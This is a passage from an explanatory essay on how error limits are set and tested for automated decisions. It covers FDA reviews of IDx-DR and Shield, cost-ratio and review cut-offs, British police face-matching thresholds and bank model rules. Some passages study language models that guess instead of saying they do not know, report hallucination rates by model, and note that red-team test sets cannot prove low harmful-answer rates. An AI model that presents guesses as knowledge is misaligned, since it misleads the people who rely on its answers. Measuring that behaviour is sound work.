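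The measured sensitivity was above 85%, but its confidence interval extended down to 81.8%. A system whose true sensitivity was exactly 85% would do at least this well in about one trial in five. By a standard calculation, finding 161 of the 198 cases, or 81%, would have been enough to reject the 75% hypothesis. The specificity result is stronger because its whole confidence interval is above the target.

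In its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA nevertheless calls 85% and 82.5% the "performance thresholds" and says they reflect regulatory requirements as well as expected enrollment. The FDA might therefore have objected to a measured sensitivity of 81%, even though the trial would have met its own criteria for success.

Some participants are missing from these figures. Of the 852 people with a grade from the reading center, the system produced a result for 819, or 96%. Ten of the other 33 had the disease. They do not count as misses because, under the instructions, clinics should retest patients without a result or refer them to a specialist. Another 40 people had no grade from the reading center. If all 40 had received grades that contradicted the system, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which is still above 75% but below the target.

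### Why the FDA accepted one miss in eight

IDx-DR missed 25 of 198 cases, or about one in eight. The Copenhagen model for emergency calls had almost the same sensitivity, 85%, but a missed cardiac arrest can kill within minutes, while diabetic retinopathy usually takes years to threaten sight. In its decision summary, the FDA reasoned that later screenings would give the system more chances to find the disease, and that yearly eye examinations would also detect it in some patients.

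The trial offers some support for this. The system detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed vision-threatening disease. When the researchers also counted people with swelling that only a second kind of scan revealed, the system detected 47 of 51. Most of the missed cases were therefore at a stage where a delay does less damage.

If the test misses a patient's disease, repeating it the next day will probably miss it again, because the test's errors are not independent. In a separate study, staff photographed 24 people ten times each, and for 23 of them the system gave the same answer every time. A test a year later is useful mainly because the disease may have progressed far enough for the system to detect it.

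False alarms also do little harm here. The 65 people the system wrongly flagged would have been sent for an eye examination, which people with diabetes are supposed to have every year anyway.

The strongest reason to accept the misses is that many patients would otherwise go untested. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. They also cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases.

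Suppose 1,000 people have the disease. If half of them see an ophthalmologist, who finds 73% of cases, 365 are diagnosed. If all 1,000 took the IDx-DR test at a routine visit to their doctor, the test would find about 870. Even if a third of those people ignored the referral, 580 would reach a specialist.

The calculation changes for someone who already sees a specialist every year and stops going after an all-clear. That person might also miss an early diagnosis of glaucoma, which IDx-DR is not designed to detect. In the trial, the system gave an all-clear to six people with a possible sign of it. The FDA required a warning about this and authorized the product only for adults with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. One miss in eight seems a reasonable limit for that group. The trial excluded patients who had already noticed their sight getting worse, and the same limit would be a poor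 one for them.

### How a later version inherits the number

Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, the new device can serve as a predicate for others, according to FDA training slides. The threshold for the next product then depends partly on how well the first one performed.

IDx-DR went through this process in 2022, when the FDA cleared version 2.3, which had a new component for judging whether a photograph was good enough to analyze. The company ran the new version on images from the original trial, without recruiting new patients, and compared the results with those of version 2.0, according to the FDA's summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*.

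| | Version 2.0 | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who received a result | 819 of 850 | 809 of 850 |
| Sensitivity among people who received a result | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 87.7% (171 of 195) |
| Sensitivity if every missing result counts as wrong | 85.2% (173 of 203) | 84.2% (171 of 203) |
| Specificity among people who received a result | 89.5% | 90.1% |

The new version's measured sensitivity is slightly higher, although it detected two fewer people with the disease. Sensitivity rose because the software gave no result for three more of the diseased participants, who were then left out of the calculation. A company could raise its reported sensitivity considerably by making the software give no result for difficult cases. A threshold for sensitivity therefore needs a second threshold for how often the system must give a result.

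Clearing version 2.3 was still sensible. The differences are small, patients without a result would go to a specialist or be tested again, and the new version could analyze the first set of photographs for more people (552 against 533). But the FDA judged it against version 2.0 rather than the original target of 85%, which version 2.3 would have missed on the most pessimistic count.

### Whether standards can drift downwards

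Comparing each product with its predecessor could lower standards gradually. If a new device may be 2 percentage points less sensitive than its predicate and still count as equivalent, a series of products that started at 87% sensitivity could reach 77% after five generations without any reviewer approving a large drop.

Some advice to manufacturers could lower thresholds from one product to the next. For companies that know how well a predicate performed but not what threshold it had to meet, Shrestha (2025), in *Definitive Guide to AI/ML SaMD Acceptance Criteria*, suggests a rule of thumb of subtracting 10 percentage points from the predicate's measured sensitivity and rounding to the nearest 5. For a competitor of IDx-DR, that gives a threshold of 75%. If the competitor's product then scored 80%, the rule would give the next company a threshold of 70%.

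Yujan Shrestha is a partner at Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications. He used a language model to extract figures from the public summaries of 784 AI devices and checked a sample by hand. The median threshold was 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, and the median results were about 90% and 92% respectively, so most devices did much better than required. His figures mix many kinds of device and do not track any series of predicates over time, so they cannot show whether standards are falling.

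The FDA can stop thresholds from declining by demanding a higher one, and Shrestha warns companies that it sometimes does. Companies may also set a high threshold for themselves to make it harder for competitors to use their product as a predicate. But his advice for a device that fails its main test includes using the label to exclude a difficult group of patients, switching to a different method of analysis, or lowering the threshold and finding a justification. Each of these can be legitimate, but a threshold changed after the test offers patients little protection, so FDA reviewers have to be able to tell when such a change is justified.

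Hospitals often have to trust the FDA's judgement without being able to check it, because the public evidence is thin. Of Shrestha's 784 summaries, 111 contained no performance figure or threshold that his software could find. In a 2021 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Eric Wu and colleagues examined 130 AI devices and found that companies had tested 126 of them only on previously collected data. In a 2024 paper in the same journal, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 authorized AI devices. These audits do not prove that the devices are unreliable, since companies may have given the FDA evidence that they did not publish.

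One existing remedy for drift within a single product line is a predetermined change control plan. In it, a company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will assess them and what performance the changed device must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The plan could require every later version to find at least 85% of cases, however well the previous version did.

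Other proposals would reduce FDA review. The Congressional Research Service reports that the agency had been considering a request to exempt several types of AI radiology devices from 510(k) requirements. Nobody outside the company would then have to examine the devices' thresholds before sale. Monitoring the devices in use would become more important, and experts disagree about whether the FDA needs new powers to do that.

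### Whether the numbers rise with the class

The FDA does not always set higher thresholds for Class III devices than for Class II devices, even though the stakes are higher. It reviewed Shield, Guardant Health's blood test for colorectal cancer, which kills more than 50,000 Americans a year, as a Class III device. The FDA (2024) describes Shield's software as algorithms and does not call it AI, but it works in a similar way. It calculates several scores from DNA fragments in the blood, one of them by logistic regression, and compares them with preset cut-offs.

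| | IDx-DR (Class II) | Shield (Class III) |
|---|---|---|
| People enrolled | 900 | 24,876 |
| Study sites | 10 | 265 |
| Sensitivity the trial had to exceed | 75% | 65% |
| Sensitivity found | 87.2% | 83.1% |
| Specificity the trial had to exceed | 77.5% | 85% |
| Specificity found | 90.7% | 89.6% |

In both trials, the lower end of the confidence interval had to be above the required level. The required sensitivity was lower for the cancer test, even though a missed cancer is more dangerous than a missed case of early eye disease. Shield found 54 of the 65 cancers in its trial, and would have met its goal with 50, or 77%.

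The alternatives help explain the low figure. Epi proColon, a blood test the FDA had already approved, found 68% of cancers in its own study, while the stool test Cologuard found 92%. About a third of people who should be screened for colorectal cancer are not, and some of them might accept a blood test. The same argument supported IDx-DR, and it has the same weakness, which is that some people might choose the blood test over a colonoscopy that would have found more.

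Shield had a higher specificity requirement than IDx-DR, probably because its false alarms have more serious consequences. A person with a positive Shield result needs a colonoscopy, which is invasive. Cancer was also rare, found in about 1 in 240 participants who had a valid colonoscopy. Among 10,000 such people, Shield would find about 35 of 42 cancers and send more than 1,000 people without cancer for a colonoscopy.

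Guardant set no goal for advanced adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Shield detected 13% of them, compared with 42% for Cologuard. The FDA asked an outside panel about the risks of such a low detection rate. The panel noted that adenomas do not seem to progress rapidly, and discussed repeat testing. The FDA's *Shield* records that the agency approved the test in July 2024.

The higher class did lead to a much larger trial and closer scrutiny. Guardant had removed one component of the test and changed the cut-offs after it started testing samples, but before the colonoscopy results were revealed. FDA staff examined these changes and concluded that they had not biased the figures. The two products show that a higher class does not always mean a higher threshold, though they are too few to establish a general rule. The threshold seems to depend more on what happens after each kind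 of error and on what test the patient would otherwise have had.

### Grading the AI's part in a decision

The FDA has proposed a different way to scale evidence when drug companies use AI to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) bases the risk of using a model on model influence (how much the decision relies on the AI compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how serious the result of a wrong decision would be).

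The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. A company wants AI alone to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay in the hospital for 24 hours. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In the second, AI checks whether vials contain the right amount of an injectable drug. A wrong amount could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch, so the AI's influence is low and the model risk is medium.

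The sample measurement has the same role as the operator's alarm at the fuel depot, which allowed the automatic shut-off to fail ten times as often. The depot's engineers had to state how often the alarm fails, but the FDA's scheme requires only a rating of high or low, which can hide a weak safeguard. Suppose 10 vials in a batch of 10,000 are underfilled and the manufacturer measures 20. The sample has about a 2% chance of including an underfilled vial. Sampling would catch a machine that underfills every vial, but the manufacturer depends almost entirely on the AI to catch occasional faults.

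The FDA wants stricter performance criteria for high-risk models than for low-risk ones, but its scheme doesn't set an error rate for each risk rating. Companies would propose their own criteria and discuss them with the agency early, much as device makers do.

The guidance was still a nonbinding draft in October 2026, according to *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a guide by the software vendor IntuitionLabs. Bilodeau (2026) reported in July that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain (*The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). The FDA (2026) now calls AI "Super Intelligence" under an executive order, so readers may need to search for any final version under that term.

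### Three ways of grading the stakes

Safety integrity levels, the AI Act and the FDA's classes all set stricter requirements when an error could do more harm, but only safety integrity levels set a numerical target for each grade.

| | Safety integrity levels | EU AI Act | FDA device classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is graded | One safety function in a particular system | An AI system, by its intended purpose or the product it belongs to | A type of medical device, by its risk and intended use |
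| What the grade triggers | A band of permitted dangerous failure rates and a stricter development process | The same duties for every high-risk system, including "appropriate" accuracy | A route to market, with more evidence required in higher classes |
| Who picks the number | The standard sets the bands, and the design team works out which one it needs | The provider | The manufacturer proposes it, and the FDA can demand a higher one |
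| Who checks it | Assessors, who must be more independent of the designers at higher levels | Usually the provider; independent assessors for some biometric systems and regulated products | FDA staff before sale, unless the device type is exempt |

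## How deployers set the point at which a system acts or asks a person

Safety integrity levels, the AI Act and the FDA's classes mainly govern whether a system is good enough to use. Once it is running, someone, often the deployer, also has to choose the cut-off that determines whether it acts or asks a person. A simple rule from decision theory sets this cut-off based on the losses from each kind of mistake. The rule requires reliable probabilities and a full count of everyone's losses, and many organizations have neither.

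### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose a bank uses software to spot fraudulent card payments. For each payment, the software estimates the probability *p* of fraud. Blocking a legitimate payment (a false alarm) costs the bank $20 in phone calls and lost goodwill. Letting a fraudulent one through (a miss) costs $1,000.

If the bank blocks the payment, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × $20. If it lets the payment through, the expected cost is *p* × $1,000. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

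*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

Here the cut-off is 20 / 1,020, or about 2%. A payment with a 3% chance of fraud is almost certainly legitimate, but the bank should still block it, because a missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a false alarm.

The rule depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so an ambulance service can use it without putting a price on a life. The service has to decide how many unnecessary ambulances it would send to avoid missing one cardiac arrest. Conversely, a service that accepts the Copenhagen model's 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest detected must regard a missed arrest as at least about 28 times as bad as a wasted trip.

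The rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the payments to which the software gives a 2% chance of fraud are fraudulent. A calibrated probability already accounts for how rare fraud is, but many scores do not. For example, Immigration Enforcement's cameras raise an alert at a similarity score of 0.64, which does not mean there is a 64% chance that the two faces belong to the same person.

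### The option of asking a person

The bank could also pass a doubtful payment to an employee. Suppose this costs $5 and the employee always gets it right.

| Estimated chance of fraud | Cheapest action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Let the payment through |
| 0.5% to 75% | Ask the employee |
| Above 75% | Block the payment |

At a 0.5% chance of fraud, letting the payment through has an expected cost of 0.005 × $1,000, or $5, the same as the cost of a review. At a 75% chance, blocking it has an expected cost of 0.25 × $20, also $5. Between these points, having an employee review the payment costs less than the expected cost of either letting it through or blocking it.

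C. K. Chow, a researcher at IBM, worked out the general theory in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In the simplest case, where every error costs the same, a system should act on its own only if

chance of error < cost of review / cost of error.

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, the system may act alone only when its estimated chance of error is 5% or less. If an error costs $10,000, the limit falls to 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

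Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how many cases the system refers at each cut-off. Suppose the bank lowers its limit from 2% to 1%, which sends 100 more cases to employees. Each of those cases had a 1% to 2% chance of error, so the bank can expect to prevent one or two errors. The reviews cost $500, so they make sense only if an error costs at least a few hundred dollars.

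### When a language model should decline to answer

A language model faces a similar choice between answering a question and replying "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess too often partly because the usual tests reward it. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for declining to answer. They also asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

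Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect a score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, a target of 75% a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and a target of 90% a penalty of 9. This is the cost-ratio rule again, with the penalty as the ratio between the harm of a wrong answer and the value of a right one. If a pharmacy thinks a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, it should set the target at 99%.

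Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical for a general test because harm depends on the question, the application and the users. A deployer knows its own application, so it is better placed to set the penalty. It still has to find out whether the model follows the instruction, which it can do by asking the same questions with several confidence targets and checking whether the model makes fewer errors as the target rises.

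Models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual knowledge, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The effort setting also affects the rate, which is only 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

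A model that often guesses can still be the better choice when mistakes do little harm. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark with 79% right answers and a score of 67. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable must have got about 12% wrong. That makes its guessing rate about 57%. The last row of the table shows the scores of Fable and Gemini 4 Carbon under a harsher penalty for wrong answers.

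| | Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 79% | 58% |
| Wrong answers | about 12% | about 4% |
| Score at a target of 50% (penalty 1) | 67 | 54 |
| Score at a target of 90% (penalty 9) | about −29 | about 22 |

The order reverses once a wrong answer does roughly three times as much harm as a right one does good. Someone looking for ideas to check later should probably prefer Fable, and someone who will act on the answers unchecked should probably prefer Gemini. But Fable might guess less if its instructions included the harsher penalty.

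Guessing rates also change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. It rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. A deployer that chose its cut-offs for one version should therefore test them again before switching to the next.

Companies' own figures can look very different. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company soon changed, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Rates of 4.2% and 51% could both be correct for one model if the first counts errors among all its answers and the second only among questions it could not answer. Anyone using such a figure to set a cut-off needs to know which of these it measures.

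### Whether a cut-off can be free of value judgements

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements. Evidence is never complete, so anyone who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

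Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He added that the same hypothesis may matter to many decisions, so no single standard of evidence could suit them all. On this view, a software company should report that a payment has a 3% chance of being fraudulent, and each bank should choose its own cut-off.

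Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that someone who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, which could also be wrong. In 2000 Heather Douglas extended his argument to earlier stages of research. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed tumors. They had to decide whether to count each borderline slide as a tumor, and their choices affected how dangerous dioxin looked. Developers of melanoma apps have the same problem when they label training images. If they label borderline moles as harmless, the app will give lower probabilities of melanoma for similar moles, whatever cut-off a hospital chooses later.

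Rudner and Douglas are right that value judgements remain in the probabilities. Jeffrey's division of labor is still the better guide to practice, because it at least separates the choice of cut-off from the estimate of the probability, so that other people can see and argue about that choice. For this to work, the provider has to pass on the probability instead of a bare yes or no, and the deployer has to disclose its cut-off.

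### A police cut-off that went up and came down again

Besides the live cameras described earlier, British police use retrospective searches, in which officers compare a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, provides the search system. It commissioned tests so that forces could satisfy themselves that they were meeting their equality duties, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025).

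In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the facial recognition system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025).

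The Home Office admitted that the system was more likely to wrongly include some groups in its results, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The ICO, the data-protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The account of the reversal is based on police documents that the reporters saw.

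The higher cut-off removed the potential matches from 42 of every 100 searches. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of those matches were the right person, which can't be determined from the published figures. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* notes that, at the police setting, the software finds the right person in more than 99% of searches if that person is in the database. When the person is not in the database, every match it suggests is wrong.

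The cost-ratio rule would also require the police to count the harm to people whom the system wrongly suggests. At some settings, it produces false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people officers had questioned because of a false match. The Home Office says trained officers carefully review the results before anyone takes further action. Still, in the decision Wilding and Boffey describe, forces complained about lost leads, while the people at risk of a false match had no say. A body that hears only about lost leads will tend to set the cut-off too low.

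Outsiders cannot check the result, because the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters which threshold was in use. A government consultation said recent tests had found no statistically significant differences by age, gender or ethnicity at current police settings, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework*. Biometric Update reports significant differences at a threshold of 0.8. Both could be true if the police use a threshold other than 0.8.

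The association of elected police and crime commissioners concluded that forces had used facial recognition "without adequate safeguards in place", DIGIT reported. The Home Office has bought a different algorithm for a new national matching service and commissioned an independent test of it, described in *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025). The Home Office says the new algorithm has no statistically significant bias, but forces will still have to choose a cut-off for it.

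### How banks grade their models

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, detect fraud and calculate how much capital they need. Their supervisors ask them to examine a model more strictly when more depends on it, but do not say how often it may be wrong.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It tells banks to judge a model's materiality from its purpose and its exposure, which is how much of the business depends on its output. A bank may only need to list an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. A model that estimates losses on a large mortgage portfolio would need much more, including critical review by experts independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force changes. Banks set their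 own performance limits and consider adjusting or rebuilding a model that falls outside them.

This guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new. In July, the agencies were still planning to request information on both, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

In *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to sort their models into tiers and to match the rigor and frequency of checks to the tier. Forvis Mazars' *Model risk management* explains that the tier depends on a model's materiality and complexity. The principles cover banks permitted to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, they apply regardless of technology, and their definition of a model is broad enough to include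 those with qualitative output. A language model that grades loan applications could therefore fall within the British principles but outside the American guidance.

Both documents define the risk mainly as harm to the bank. The Federal Reserve refers to "adverse financial consequences", and the British text lists harm to the bank's finances, legal compliance and reputation. Neither definition mentions customers whom a model wrongly rejects, although other laws, such as those against discrimination, give customers some protection.

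Leaving applicants' losses out of the calculation can considerably change the cut-off at which a bank refuses a loan. Suppose a default costs the bank $10,000, and refusing a good customer costs it $500 in lost profit. The bank should then refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 500 / 10,500, or about 4.8%. If a good customer who is refused also loses $1,500 by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate, the full cost of a false alarm is $2,000, and the cut-off rises to 2,000 / 12,000, or about 17%. A bank that ignores the customer's loss therefore refuses applicants between 4.8% and 17% whom it would otherwise accept.

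### Apple's target of one in a trillion

A deployer may choose a much stricter limit when a false alarm would badly damage the deployer itself. In August 2021 Apple announced software that would compare photos bound for its iCloud storage service with known images of child sexual abuse. Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account would be less than one in a trillion per year, which across a billion accounts means fewer than one false flag every thousand years on average.

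No image-matching software is that reliable on a single photo, so Apple planned to reach the target by requiring about 30 matches before an employee looked at an account. For example, if the software wrongly matches one photo in a million, a customer with a million photos will have one false match on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 15 or more false matches is about 0.3 in a trillion, so half of Apple's requirement would have been enough.

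One error on a person's photos can make others more likely. Apple's software was designed to treat slightly altered copies of an image as the same, so if it wrongly matched one picture from a burst of 30 nearly identical ones, it might match them all. People could also cause errors on purpose. Within weeks of the announcement, researchers created pairs of different images that the matching software could not tell apart.

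The target also covered only false alarms. Someone with 29 known abuse images would have stayed below the limit, and Apple gave no comparable figure for how many offenders it would miss. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. Many critics had objected that governments could make Apple search for other kinds of images, a concern that a lower error rate would not have addressed.

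### Scores that are not probabilities

Chow's rule works only with accurate estimates of how likely the system is to be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when those estimates contain errors.

Mistakes in a system's estimates of its own error rate matter more when stakes are high. In the earlier case, a review costs $5 and an error costs $10,000, so the system should act alone only when the chance of error is below 0.05%. If it reports a 0.04% chance of error for each of 10,000 cases, it will handle them all itself. But if its real error rate on those cases is 0.4%, it will make about 40 errors and cost its owner about $400,000, while reviewing every case would have cost $50,000. The owner may take a long time to notice, because it would have expected only four errors and might never hear about most of the 40.

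*Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate cut-off for each category the system can choose, and reports better results on remote-sensing images. This could help a bank whose software is overconfident about one type of fraud but not another. Separate cut-offs are harder to apply to groups of people. If a police system produces more false matches for Black women than for white women at a given similarity score, that score is weaker evidence of a match for a Black woman. Separate cut-offs could even out the difference, but the police would have to record or guess each person's ethnicity, and many people would object to a different standard for each race.

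Calibration also degrades as fraudsters change their methods, so a score that meant a 2% chance of fraud in January may mean 5% by June. The Federal Reserve asks banks to compare a model's output with actual outcomes and to consider recalibrating the model when the two diverge. To do this, a bank needs to learn the outcomes of a sample of the cases it decided automatically. If it blocks every payment above the cut-off and never investigates them, it will not find out how many were legitimate.

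### Reviewers who approve everything

So far the human reviewer has been perfect. If reviewers catch only some of the system's errors, the limit for acting without them becomes

cost of review / (cost of error × share of errors the reviewer catches).

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, review is worth its cost when the system's error rate is above 5%, assuming reviewers catch every error. That limit rises to 10% if they catch half the errors and 25% if they catch a fifth. If they approve everything, paying them achieves nothing at any error rate. When the limit is higher because reviewers miss errors, the system is no safer and review does little to protect people, so the deployer needs a more accurate system or some other safeguard.

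Reviewers can miss a large share of errors. For a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right but only about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. These drops are large enough to take seriously, even though no patient's care depended on the answers, which may have made the radiologists less careful than usual.

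In some workplaces, reviewers spend too little time on each case to judge it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the process was meant to speed up payment for routine care.

High stakes can make this problem worse. When an error costs $10,000, Chow's rule sends every case with more than a 0.05% chance of error to a person. Most of these cases will be fine, and a reviewer who has approved a thousand in a row has little reason to check the next one closely. Users of AI agents that ask for permission before each step are in much the same position. A deployer can't tell from the approval rate whether reviewers are paying attention, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything. It can find out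 by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. It can also ask reviewers to assess each case before they see the system's assessment.

### When workload sets the cut-off

Many organizations set the cut-off for human review according to how many cases their staff can handle. Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 cases a day with AI. A review costs $5 and an error costs $500, so staff should check every case with more than a 1% chance of error. There are 800 of these, but staff can review only 200. The office sends them the 200 cases most likely to be wrong, which raises the cut-off from 1% to, say, 6%.

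The office is now acting as if an error cost only $5 / 0.06, or about $83. If the 600 cases it skips each day have an average error chance of 2.5%, they will produce 15 errors costing $7,500, while reviewing them would cost $3,000. The manager therefore has a good argument for hiring more reviewers, but only if the office counts the full $500 cost of each error. If most of that cost falls on claimants who wrongly lose their benefits, the current arrangement may look efficient to the office.

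A shortage of staff or equipment is a legitimate reason to change a cut-off temporarily, as when an ambulance service has no vehicles left to send. The deployer should then record both the cut-off it is using and the one it would use without the shortage, so that others can see the gap. A manager can hide the shortage by telling the same staff to review all 800 cases. The office can then truthfully report that a person checked every case, even though each one got only a quarter of the time.

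## How much evidence shows that a threshold is met

A 1% error limit applies to all the cases a system will ever handle, but a test covers only a sample of them. By chance, a system can do better in the test than it will in use.

Suppose a hospital wants software that sorts referral letters by urgency, and will accept at most 1% wrong. It tests the software on 100 letters and finds no errors. Software that gets 2% of letters wrong would also sort all 100 correctly 13% of the time, since 0.98¹⁰⁰ is about 0.13. To allow for luck, the hospital can calculate an upper confidence bound, the highest true error rate still consistent with the result. At the usual 95% confidence, this is the rate at which software would have a 5% chance of making no errors. For 100 letters the bound is about 3%, so the hospital has not yet shown that the software meets its limit.

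For a required minimum, such as a sensitivity, the lower bound matters instead, as it did in IDx-DR's trial.

### The zero-failure rule

The smallest test that can support a limit is one in which nothing goes wrong. If a system makes an error with probability *p* in each case, and the errors are independent, it gets through *n* cases without an error with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

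*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*.

| Limit | Error-free test needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% of cases | 29 cases |
| 1% of cases | 299 cases |
| 0.1% of cases | 2,995 cases |
| 1 in 5,000 demands (the fuel depot's shut-off) | about 15,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years |
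| 10⁻⁹ per hour | about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

Only cases in which the error could occur count towards the total. To show that the Copenhagen model misses fewer than 1% of cardiac arrests, the ambulance service would need 299 confirmed arrests, all detected. At the rate of arrests in the study, that would take about 45,500 calls, or four months of work.

A company that sets several error limits needs more test cases to show that each one is met. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which deals with software that reads financial documents, suggests dividing the permitted 5% chance of a false pass among the limits. If a bank sets a limit of 0.1% for each of five kinds of entry, such as amounts and account numbers, each kind is allowed a 1% chance of a false pass and needs 4,603 error-free entries instead of 2,995.

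Many tests of chatbots are too small to support strict limits. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 would give none 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The largest set in that review has 2,100 prompts, and a model with a perfect result on it could still give harmful answers at a rate of 0.14%.

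### When the test finds an error

One error in the hospital's test raises the number of letters needed from 299 to 473, and a second raises it to 628. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing AI that learns by trial and error, gives similar figures for a limit of 5% at 90% confidence: 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

The hospital has to choose the size of the test beforehand. If it plans to test 299 letters, finds one error and then extends the test to 473, it gives the software two chances to pass. Software with a true error rate of exactly 1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Testing one version after another has a larger effect. If a company tests ten versions, each with a true error rate of 1%, and uses 299 new letters for each, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Statisticians have methods that account for repeated looks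 at the results, but these need more cases.

Zero-failure tests also reject many good systems. Software that gets 0.5% of letters wrong, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 299 letters and so failing the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore recommends that testers limit both the chance of passing a bad system and the chance of failing a good one. If the hospital tested nearly 2,000 letters and allowed up to 12 errors, it could keep the chance of passing a bad system at 5% and pass software with the 0.5% error rate about 80% of the time.

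### Why testing cannot show the lowest rates

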